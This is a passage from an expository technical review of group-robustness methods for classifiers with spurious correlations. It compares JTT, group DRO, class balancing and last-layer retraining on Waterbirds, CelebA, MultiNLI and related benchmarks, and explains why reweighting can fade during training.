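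Results on photographs are similar when the mistakes come from a trained classifier. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that 1 to 33 percent of the training images have true group labels. It trains a classifier on these to predict the groups of the rest, then runs group DRO. It beats methods that use no group labels on four image datasets and comes close to group DRO with every label. In one experiment, Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's predictions with true labels flipped at random, at rates that matched the classifier's pattern of mistakes, and group DRO performed about the same. The number and type of mistakes therefore seem to matter more than which images are mislabeled, at least for this kind of classifier. JTT's mistakes are less like random flips because they fall on images that are hard for a network to classify.

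In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), minority-group accuracy also rises with the share of training examples that have true group labels. Group DRO keeps improving until it reaches the accuracy it has when all examples are labeled. Worst-off DRO, a competing method, is more accurate at several of the lower shares but stops improving once enough examples are labeled.

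### The same images with a harder attribute

Joshi and colleagues tested eight methods and standard training in a benchmark that required training more than 5,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and picked the three with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They then trained three models with each of those combinations and reported the best average. The table shows some of the resulting worst-group accuracies. Group balancing is another name for equal sampling.

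| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun | SpuCoSun (Fast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Group balancing, true groups | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 64.4% |
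| Group DRO, true groups | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% |

The last two columns come close to a controlled experiment because they use two versions of SpuCoSun whose images differ only in the objects shown. The dataset contains four classes of scene, such as residential or recreational places, and each class usually appears with one type of object, made by an image generator. In the fast version, for example, all the sports equipment is golf balls, which a network learns to recognise early. In the other version it is basketballs, golf balls or tennis balls, which take longer to learn.

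When the attribute takes longer to learn, the network starts to use the scene before it has finished learning the objects. Its early outputs then separate the groups less clearly, and Joshi and colleagues found that the inference methods put more minority images into majority groups. On this slower version, JTT's worst-group accuracy is 8 points lower than on the fast version, and SPARE's is 4 points lower. On the fast version, the three inference methods together match the two methods that use true groups, but they are 6 points behind on the slower one.

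This supports a link between recovery and accuracy, with two reservations. First, EIIL is slightly more accurate on the version where the attribute is slower to learn, and there it also slightly outperforms group DRO with the true groups. Second, part of the 6-point gap comes from group balancing, which gains 5.5 points on that version, so changing the attribute affects the second stage as well as the inferred groups.

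The benchmark also includes cases where perfect groups don't give the best result. On SpuCoSun (Fast), SPARE scores 66.3 percent and balancing with the true groups scores 64.4, although both figures vary by about 1.5 points between runs. The difference is clearer on Waterbirds, where SPARE is 3.5 points ahead and the variation is below one point. Training with true groups therefore doesn't set an upper limit, although the gap-closed calculation treats it as one. SPARE's lead doesn't mean that worse groups are better, because SPARE also has more settings to adjust, such as the number of clusters, and its second stage samples from these clusters instead of the annotated groups. On SpuCoAnimals, which has four classes of birds and dogs, true groups are 5 points ahead of the best inference method.

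### Choosing settings by the quality of the groups

If more accurate inferred groups reliably led to higher worst-group accuracy, researchers could choose a method's settings by checking the groups, without training a second model for most combinations of settings. Normally, they have to infer the groups, train a second model and measure its worst-group accuracy for every combination, so tuning these methods takes about 100 times as much computation as tuning others. Joshi and colleagues propose instead applying the inference step to validation images with known groups and measuring how often it correctly sorts them into majority and minority.

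This group-inference accuracy correlates strongly and positively with the final worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, though somewhat less strongly for SPARE. Joshi and colleagues call the approach promising. They plot the correlations, but their discussion of the idea doesn't give coefficients or the worst-group accuracy of the settings it would select.

A correlation across all settings could also be misleading. The worst settings in the recommended ranges reach at most 30 percent of the best settings' worst-group accuracy. If poor groups cause many of these failures, the correlation will be strong even when group-inference accuracy can't be used to pick the best setting from the good ones. The flipped-label calculation suggests this could happen, since worst-group accuracy hardly changes once the groups are fairly precise.

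Another difficulty is that the validation groups are balanced and the training groups are not. On SpuCoSun, three quarters of the validation images belong to minority groups, compared with 1.5 percent of the training images. Suppose a method finds every minority image and wrongly flags 2 percent of the majority. Its accuracy on the validation set is 99.5 percent, but its precision on the training set is only 43 percent, because 2 percent of the majority outnumbers the whole minority. Weighting the validation groups by their training shares would give the precision of the inferred groups used in the second stage. Tuning second-stage settings, such as JTT's upweight factor, would still require full training runs, because these settings don't affect the inferred groups.

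## Why can worst-group accuracy rise when recovery is poor?

JTT's error set on Waterbirds consists mostly of images from outside the worst group, yet upweighting it raises worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 percent. Upweighting the set may balance the classes, removing the network's bias towards the more common label. Or it may change each group's share of the total training weight enough to weaken the link between background and label, even though the set doesn't isolate the minority groups.

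JTT makes both changes at once. At an upweight factor of 100, waterbirds go from 23 to 64 percent of the total weight, and most of the association between background and label disappears. Separating the two explanations requires experiments that make one change while keeping the other factor roughly constant.

### Swapping and removing images

Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group and trained the second network again. Worst-group accuracy was 86 percent instead of 86.7, and JTT's results can vary by more than that between runs. The swap kept the number of images from each group the same, so the mix of groups seems to matter far more than which images represent them.

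The swap is a weaker test for the worst group than for the others. The error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so any random draw of 49 images from that group would include at least 42 of the same ones. For landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, a random draw would change most of the images.

Liu and colleagues also removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set, and worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 percent, even though the set had improved by the usual measures. In the reconstructed counts, 121 images remain and 49 of them are waterbirds on land, so removing the others raises worst-group precision from 19 to about 40 percent and leaves recall at 87.5 percent.

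Liu and colleagues point to label imbalance. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so upweighting them helps even when their background is the usual one. The effective composition suggests another possible cause. At an upweight factor of 100, the reduced set would give landbirds on water a weight of 6,916 and waterbirds on water only 1,057. Waterbirds would make up about 13 percent of the weight among images with water and 56 percent among images with land. That reverses the original link, so a network could lower its loss by associating water with landbirds. Waterbirds on water, normally an easy group, might become the worst one. These shares are calculated from reconstructed counts, and Liu and colleagues don't report which group had the 80.7 percent.

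A smaller upweight factor might have avoided the loss. For the reduced set, the background would become uninformative at a factor of about 33. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they retuned the factor after this removal. In similar experiments in the paper's appendix, they kept all settings fixed and acknowledge that this could explain the lower accuracy. One of those experiments removes every majority image from the error set. On Waterbirds this is nearly the same change, because the set has only four landbirds on land. The six-point drop may therefore have occurred because the factor no longer suited the set, rather than because the missing images were valuable in themselves.

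### Changing the class mix but not the background link

In another group of experiments in the appendix, Liu and colleagues kept the error set at its original size but replaced its minority images with random minority images, its majority images with random majority images, or both. Unlike in the first swap, they drew the replacements without regard to label, which changes how many waterbirds the set contains. The shares below are expected values at an upweight factor of 100, calculated from the reconstructed counts.

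| Error set | Waterbirds, share of total weight | Waterbirds among images with water | Waterbirds among images with land | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 68% | 56% | 86.7% |
| Each image swapped within its group | 64% | 68% | 56% | 86% |
| Waterbirds on water removed | 36% | 13% | 56% | 80.7% |
| Minority images replaced | 57% | 62% | 41% | slightly lower than original |
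| Majority images replaced | 30% | 38% | 26% | much lower than original |
| Both replaced | 23% | 32% | 16% | low |
| Random sample of all images | 23% | 85% | 2% | low |

Replacing the majority images comes closest to separating the two explanations. The gap between the two background columns stays at 12 points, so the background is about as informative as before. But the waterbirds' share of the weight falls from 64 to 30 percent, and worst-group accuracy drops sharply. The choice of images within a group mattered little in the first swap, so the class mix is the more likely cause. Liu and colleagues also suggest that label balance may be the reason, but they don't rule out others.

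Replacing the minority images cuts the expected recall of the worst group from 87.5 percent to about 49 percent, but accuracy falls only slightly. This replacement hardly changes the class mix.

When both parts are replaced, recovery of the two minority groups combined doesn't change. Precision is still 45.5 percent, recall 48.8 percent, and minority images' share of the total weight 39 percent. But worst-group accuracy is low. Pooled precision and recall don't reflect the difference because they don't distinguish a waterbird on land from a landbird on water.

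Class balance isn't enough either. Liu and colleagues also removed the minority images from the set and upweighted only the majority images, and worst-group accuracy fell significantly. By the same arithmetic, waterbirds, the rarer class, would then have 78 percent of the total weight, but they would also have 99 percent of the weight among images with water. The background would therefore predict the label even better than in the original data.

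### Balancing classes without inferring groups

If class balance is responsible for much of the gain, a method that only balances the classes should do about as well as JTT. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this on the same four datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They balanced the classes either by drawing examples of the rarer class more often (reweighting) or by discarding examples of the larger class (subsampling). For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

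| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting, true groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

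Class reweighting is 2.1 points ahead of JTT on average, though it infers no groups. Most of that lead comes from CelebA, where JTT's result varies by 7.7 points between runs. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the methods without group labels on any dataset, except for class subsampling on CivilComments. These results show no advantage for JTT over balancing the classes.

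CivilComments is the only dataset here on which JTT clearly improves on ERM, and class reweighting improves on ERM by almost as much (6.2 points, against 6.5 for JTT). This fits Liu and colleagues' caveat that label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

MultiNLI is a useful control because its three classes are already equal in size, so class balancing has nothing to correct, and it scores within half a point of ERM. Class balancing therefore can't explain the rise from 67.9 to 72.6 percent that Liu and colleagues reported for JTT on MultiNLI. However, Idrissi and colleagues found no such rise, so the gain may depend on the settings or on how the baseline was tuned.

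Class balancing multiplies all the weights in a class by the same number, so each group keeps its share of its class and the spurious correlation is not removed. With equal class weights on Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would still be right on 95 percent of the weighted data. On CelebA, men would still be 5.7 percent of blond people, but blond men would go from 0.9 to 2.9 percent of the total weight. A network that misclassifies blond men partly because it favors "not blond" can then improve its accuracy on them without relying less on gender.

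Worst-group accuracy also depends on how settings are chosen, whichever method is used. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 13.1 for class reweighting and 19.7 for JTT. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect with JTT, which dropped from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on CelebA. A method can therefore score well despite recovering groups poorly, partly because researchers used true group labels to choose its settings.

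### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining leaves a trained network's features unchanged, so it shows the effect of group composition more directly. The original version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses held-out data with equal numbers from every group, so it needs group labels for that data. Its premise is that a standard network learns features of both the bird and the background, but its last layer gives the background too much weight.

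LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, compared unbalanced, class-balanced and group-balanced versions of the held-out data. They used half of each validation set for retraining. Their CivilComments figures are for four groups, with all identities merged into one attribute, so they aren't comparable with results for the 16 overlapping groups.

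| Held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On CivilComments, class balancing accounts for 22.8 points of the 24.2-point difference between the first and last rows. On CelebA it accounts for about 32 of 45 points, and the rest requires group labels. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, only group balancing helps. The Waterbirds results are all high because that validation set already has half of each bird type on each background.

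LaBonte and colleagues also varied the amount of worst-group data. For CelebA they began with 92 held-out images from each group, then replaced blond men with blond women, which kept the class balance and the total fixed. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7 percent with all 92 blond men, 78.2 percent with 23, and 61.1 percent with about two. A standard network trained without class balancing reached 44.1 percent. The accuracy with about two blond men must come almost entirely from class balance, because balancing the classes during standard training gives 66.3 percent even without retraining the last layer.

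The first few worst-group images therefore matter most, which matches the flipped-label calculation of Stromberg and colleagues. LaBonte and colleagues say that the first quarter of the worst-group data yields 67 percent of the gain on average, but their figures for the individual datasets average 56 percent and range from 7 percent on Waterbirds to 95 percent on CivilComments.

### A gain without better data?

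In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues randomly split the ordinary training set. They trained a network on 95 percent of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5 percent, balancing the classes both times. Minority examples were as scarce in the second part as in the first. Compared with a class-balanced network trained on the whole set, this still raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3 to 74.1 percent on CelebA and from 60.2 to 80.7 percent on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was unchanged on Waterbirds and three points lower on MultiNLI. They used no group labels, even for choosing settings, and called the result a "free lunch" that they couldn't explain.

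They then tried to improve the held-out data by selecting images with a method called selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). SELF chooses at most 500 held-out examples that a model misclassifies or that two models disagree on, balances their classes, and adjusts the existing last layer on them. In one version, the two models are the finished network and a copy saved earlier in training. In another, the second model is the finished network with some units in its last layer switched off at random (dropout). The table shows the results on CelebA, with the variation between runs.

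| How SELF selects images | Blond men among selected images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 1% | 80.2% ± 6.4 |
| Disagreement with an earlier copy | 2% | 83.9% ± 0.9 |
| Errors of an earlier copy | 7% | 80.4% ± 3.9 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 13% | 85.7% ± 1.6 |
| Errors of the finished network | 25% | 83.0% ± 6.1 |

The share of blond men varies by a factor of about 25, while worst-group accuracy varies by less than six points and doesn't follow the same order. A random selection of 500 images would include only about five blond men, and its recovery is by definition no better than chance, but it still reaches 80.2 percent worst-group accuracy.

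LaBonte and colleagues infer that both the particular examples and their group balance matter. Some of these averages are too noisy to support this, because they come from three runs that can differ by several points. Tuning may also explain why a random selection does better than class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set (73.7 percent). LaBonte and colleagues chose SELF's settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled images, but used fixed settings for the full retraining.

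### Testing the explanation directly

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the "free lunch" in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their first hypothesis was neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average. Majority images dominate that average, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features might serve the minority badly. Features of unseen images don't collapse this way, so retraining the last layer on them could find the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples. Some theory links such a boundary with good worst-group accuracy.

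The evidence went against each step. Hill and colleagues measured the ratio of feature spread within classes to spread between classes, which approaches zero under neural collapse. The ratio dropped at first, then stayed roughly constant on all four datasets, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. The retrained layer was still some way from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual training. A group's smallest margin also correlated weakly with its test accuracy, at about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

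Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, which is the number of minority examples in a class divided by the number of majority examples, from 0.05 to 1.0. They varied it separately for the first training stage and for the held-out data, while keeping the classes equal and the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, the network without the retraining stage was also trained on the held-out examples.

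Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining substantially raised worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the first-stage data, and tended to reduce it when the held-out ratio was lower. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished methods, because they set the group composition of the data themselves and changed it in both directions.

They also report correlations between the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining and that of standard training with the same balance. Averaged over the ratios, the correlations are 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the individual values is only 0.35. These correlations add less evidence than the experiment itself, because two accuracies that both rise with the group ratio will be highly correlated whether or not balance is the only cause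 of the improvement.

When neither stage used class balancing, retraining on held-out data with the training set's group proportions did not beat standard training by more than the variation between runs on any of the four datasets. The "free lunch" therefore seems to depend on rebalancing the classes or the groups.

Hill and colleagues attribute the remaining gains, on CelebA and CivilComments, to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in both stages by drawing the rarer class more often. Over a long training run, this can lower a full network's worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but retraining a single layer on fixed features avoids the problem. Hill and colleagues found that class-balanced last-layer retraining could match the best class-balanced network even when the first stage had used a poor balancing method. The retraining recovered accuracy that a better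 first stage would also have achieved.

### Implicit group balancing

Hill and colleagues describe both class-balanced retraining and a related method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), as implicit group balancing, because they make the held-out data more balanced across groups without using group labels. The term fits AFR better, since class balancing doesn't change the group ratio within each class, which Hill and colleagues varied in their main experiment. Class balancing changes only each group's share of the total, and not always towards equality. On Waterbirds, it would raise the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2 to 2.5 percent but reduce the share of landbirds on water from 3.8 to 2.5 percent.

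Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced AFR in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. AFR fully trains a standard network on 80 percent of the training data, then retrains the last layer on the other 20 percent. After the first stage, the network correctly classifies nearly all the images it trained on but still does badly on unseen minority images. AFR can therefore detect minority images in the held-out 20 percent without stopping the first stage early, which JTT has to do.

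Write $\hat p_i$ for the probability that the first network gives to the correct label of held-out example $i$, and $\beta_{y_i}$ for one divided by the number of held-out examples in its class. The weight of the example is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}.$$

The factor $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes, and the exponential gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. At $\gamma = 0$, the exponential equals 1 for every example, so only class balancing remains. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an image whose correct label gets a probability near 0 counts about 81 times as much as an image of the same class whose correct label gets a probability near 1. If the probability is 0.5, the image counts nine times as much. AFR also penalises large changes to the last layer, to avoid losing accuracy on the majority groups or overfitting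 the small held-out set.

With $\gamma = 4.4$ on Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues report that the four groups receive 23, 15, 31 and 31 percent of the total weight. The two minority groups, second and third in this list, receive 46 percent of the weight but make up 5 percent of the images. If the list follows the dataset's usual order, with landbirds first and land before water, waterbirds make up 67 percent of the weight among images with water and 57 percent among images with land. JTT's error set gives almost the same figures, 68 and 56 percent, at an upweight factor of 100. AFR reaches these proportions without defining an inferred set, by giving many images intermediate weights.

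Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR improves mainly because of this shift in group balance. Their experiments control the balance by removing examples, so they support this explanation by analogy. The experiments don't separate the effect of AFR's loss-based weights on group balance from other effects of emphasising difficult images.

### Where composition is not enough

These experiments show that changing the composition of the training data can raise worst-group accuracy without cleanly separating the minority groups. When the classes are very unequal in size, balancing them accounts for much of the gain. But datasets with the same composition can still give different results.

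Idrissi and colleagues balance classes by either subsampling or reweighting, and each group's expected share of the training data is the same under both methods. Worst-group accuracy is nevertheless lower with subsampling, at 51.2 percent against 67.5 on CivilComments and 82.4 against 86.1 on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling can discard too many examples of a small group. On Waterbirds, it would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. The explanation is less convincing for CivilComments, where all the toxic comments would remain, along with more than 11,000 non-toxic ones that mention an identity.

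It also matters whether the network has seen the data before. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer with balanced classes on the data from the first stage, worst-group accuracy barely changed from the original network's. On CivilComments it was 61.9 percent, compared with 77.9 for held-out data, and on CelebA it was 66.9, compared with 73.0. The held-out figures are the best of four ways of splitting the data, which inflates them a little, but the CivilComments gap is too large for that to explain most of it. Retraining on data already seen may have little effect for the same reason given for group DRO on CelebA, where the network already fitted its training data and had little loss left to reduce. Neither LaBonte and colleagues nor Hill and colleagues test this directly.

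Hill and colleagues also found three combinations of balancing methods, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, with which last-layer retraining beat every standard network by at least one standard deviation. They suggest that the particular held-out examples may matter in these cases. They do not resolve how better-balanced data changes the last layer's reliance on each feature, or why standard training learns useful features of the bird or the hair when the spurious attribute already predicts the label so well.

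## Why can the gain vanish when the groups are recovered well?

Worst-group accuracy can stay low even when a method trains on the correct groups. The benchmark's own group labels have 100 percent precision and recall, so if worst-group accuracy is still low with them, the cause must be something other than recovery, such as the training procedure, the data or the choice of settings. The same causes affect methods that infer their groups, but are harder to separate from mistakes in the inferred groups.

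### Weights can fade during training

Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the correct group labels on three benchmarks and varied how closely the network could fit its training data. They compared the usual settings with a stronger penalty on large network parameters (10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA) and with stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

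| Dataset | Settings | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data | ERM, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 100.0% | 76.9% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Usual | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Usual | 99.0% | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 21.3% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 74.2% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
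| CelebA | Early stopping | 85.1% | 88.3% | 25.0% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 83.3% | 77.7% | 66.0% |

With the usual settings, correct group labels add nothing to worst-group accuracy on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI, but under a strong penalty they add 49 points on CelebA. Recovery is perfect in all of these comparisons, so it can't explain the difference. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO keeps a 17-point lead there even when it fits every training image. A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

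The weights that a method gives to its examples seem to matter less as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82 percent of the test images on average, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed on 78 percent. (The first figure is slightly flattering, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine runs.)

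Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and a penalty on large parameters both preserved some of the effect of the weights, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes rather than groups, so their experiment applies to group weights only by analogy. A small follow-up, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reports results consistent with theirs.

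### Why the weights fade

A linear model with two parameters, both starting at zero, shows the mechanism when it is trained on one example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The parameters (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit the example perfectly. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount at every step, so it ends at (1, 1). If the example had a different weight, the model would approach (1, 1) at a different speed but still end there.

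Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a general version for the squared loss. Each training step adds a multiple of every training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of these multiples. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one reachable set of parameters fits all the data. Any reweighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore reaches the same solution as ERM. The result covers weights that change during training, as in group DRO, and extends approximately to very wide neural networks.

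Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero. Write $m$ for an example's margin, meaning how far its score is on the correct side of the decision boundary. When the margin is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so an example with weight $\lambda$ contributes

$$\lambda e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln \lambda)}.$$

Upweighting by 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. That is a big change when margins are around 5 but a small one when they are around 100. On data that the model can separate perfectly, the margins keep growing. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that for linear models on such data, the weights affect how fast the model converges but not its final direction, which is that of the boundary with the widest margin.

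A different loss can prevent the fading. If the loss falls like $1/m$ instead of $e^{-m}$, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin is. Zhai and colleagues compared the two kinds of loss on six images of handwritten digits. After 10 million passes, the direction of the reweighted model differed from that of ERM by about 0.06 with the logistic loss. With the slower-falling loss, the difference was above 0.22 and still growing. This illustrates the theorem, but six images are weak evidence about real benchmarks.

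Regularisation restores the effect of the weights only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. For the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that when the regularised training loss falls below $\epsilon$, the model's outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This agrees with the table above, where group DRO does best under the settings that lower its training accuracy.

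The theory assumes linear or extremely wide networks and very long training. Its guarantee that reweighted training reaches zero loss also requires every example's weight to converge to a positive value. JTT meets this condition because its weights on Waterbirds are always 100 or 1. The effective composition calculated for JTT's second stage therefore describes the data that the network trains on, but a long run without regularisation could cancel much of the effect of that composition. Early stopping is not a complete remedy, as Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

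### Larger networks and memorised examples

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the group labels correct, weighted every group equally, and varied the model's size. The accuracies below are 100 percent minus the published error rates.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network, reweighted | 74.4% |
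| CelebA | Large networks that fit all training images, reweighted | below 40% |
| CelebA | Large network, subsampled | 84.9% |
| Waterbirds | Best small model, reweighted | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Best model that fits all training images, reweighted | 57.6% |

Average accuracy rose with size, so someone looking only at the average would have chosen the models that did worst on the minority.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a model large enough to fit every training example tends to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest. On Waterbirds, a rule based on the background leaves 240 of the 4,795 training images to memorise. If a rule based on the bird alone were wrong on 10 percent of the images, it would leave about 480, so the model would tend to learn the background rule. Upweighting the minority doesn't change either number.

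Subsampling does change how many images each rule leaves to memorise. With 56 images from every group, the background rule leaves 112 of the 224 images and the bird rule about 22. This would explain why subsampling worked on CelebA with the same group labels and only 3.4 percent of the images. Byrd and Lipton also found that discarding images changed a network's predictions when weighting did not. Subsampling gives the discarded images a weight of zero, which the convergence condition of Zhai and colleagues excludes.

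Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model that can use added noise features to memorise examples. The worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise features and below one quarter with none. However, they assume that at most one example in 2,001 is a minority example, a far smaller share than in Waterbirds. In their simulations, which used a milder imbalance of one minority example in ten, larger models did worse on the worst group only if the groups were unequal in size and the spurious feature was less noisy than the genuine one.

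### Too few minority examples

Even when the group labels are correct and the weights have a lasting effect, the Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Reweighting these images can't add new birds or backgrounds. When Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on this dataset with a strong penalty, accuracy on this group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images. For landbirds on land, the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point.

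They tried to correct for this by adding a term to each group's loss that grows as the group gets smaller. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, the training objective becomes

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \left[ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right].$$

With $C = 2$, the best value on the validation set, the extra term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Group DRO therefore keeps upweighting the small group after its training loss has fallen below the others. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds, but average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones.

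This experiment kept the labels and images fixed, so it shows that training can make better or worse use of the same small group. The last-layer experiment of LaBonte and colleagues measures the effect of scarcity more directly. With a quarter as many blond men and the same class balance, worst-group accuracy fell by about 10 points.

Giving a small group too much weight can also backfire. On MultiNLI, sampling the six groups equally makes each entailment pair with a negation word count about 23 times as much as in the original data. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasises the rare group to the detriment of the others, which would explain why equal sampling scored below ERM. Group DRO avoids the problem by adjusting its weights to the losses. Sagawa and colleagues give an example in which no fixed weights would reach its solution. The second stage matters for inferred groups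 too, as the six-point spread in GIC's Waterbirds results showed.

### A second shortcut

Groups can be exactly right for one spurious attribute but leave out another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The label is the type of car, and the two spurious attributes are the background and an object that appears next to the car. The training set has 4,000 images per class, according to the paper's supplement, so class balancing has nothing to correct.

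Suppose the background and the object each agree with the label in 95 percent of the training images, independently within each class. Grouping the images by label and background and weighting the groups equally makes the background uninformative about the label. But the object still agrees with the label in 95 percent of the reweighted data. A classifier could use only the object and misclassify every car whose object disagrees with the label, even though the background groups are recovered perfectly.

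On both UrbanCars and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Li and colleagues found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. The arithmetic above doesn't predict an increase. In a logistic model trained to its optimum on these two attributes, the coefficient on the object would stay the same when the background became uninformative. Under a penalty on large parameters or a short training run, however, each attribute's coefficient is smaller when the other also predicts the label, so making one uninformative increases the coefficient on the other. The remedies for fading weights could therefore make a second shortcut more of a problem, though this is an inference and not a reported result.

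The digits experiment of Chen, Xiong and colleagues also had two misleading attributes, and accuracy stayed about 11 points below the best possible even with the true split into majority and minority. Later work addresses several shortcuts at once. Li and colleagues propose a method called Last Layer Ensemble, and *MiMu* (2025) studies the problem in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

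### Wrong class labels

Mislabelled examples cause trouble for any method that looks for a network's mistakes. Suppose that 1 percent of the Waterbirds training labels, or 48 images, were wrong. A briefly trained network would probably disagree with most of these labels, so those images would enter JTT's error set. If all 48 did, an upweight factor of 100 would give them a total weight of 4,800, about as much as all the waterbirds on land.

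Oracle group labels would not solve this, because a group depends on the class label as well as the background. If 1 percent of landbirds on land were mislabelled as waterbirds, 35 of them would join about 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. More than a third of the annotated worst group would then be landbirds, and group DRO would train the model to fit their wrong labels.

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, removed likely label errors from JTT's error set before upweighting it. They dropped examples whose features lay far from their class average, allowing for the spread in each direction. They used MultiNLI and FEVER, in which a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In both datasets, the spurious attribute is a negation word. The table gives worst-group accuracy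 with its standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | JTT without outliers | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 72.0% ± 1.0 | 75.5% ± 1.5 | 77.3% ± 0.4 | 1,821 |
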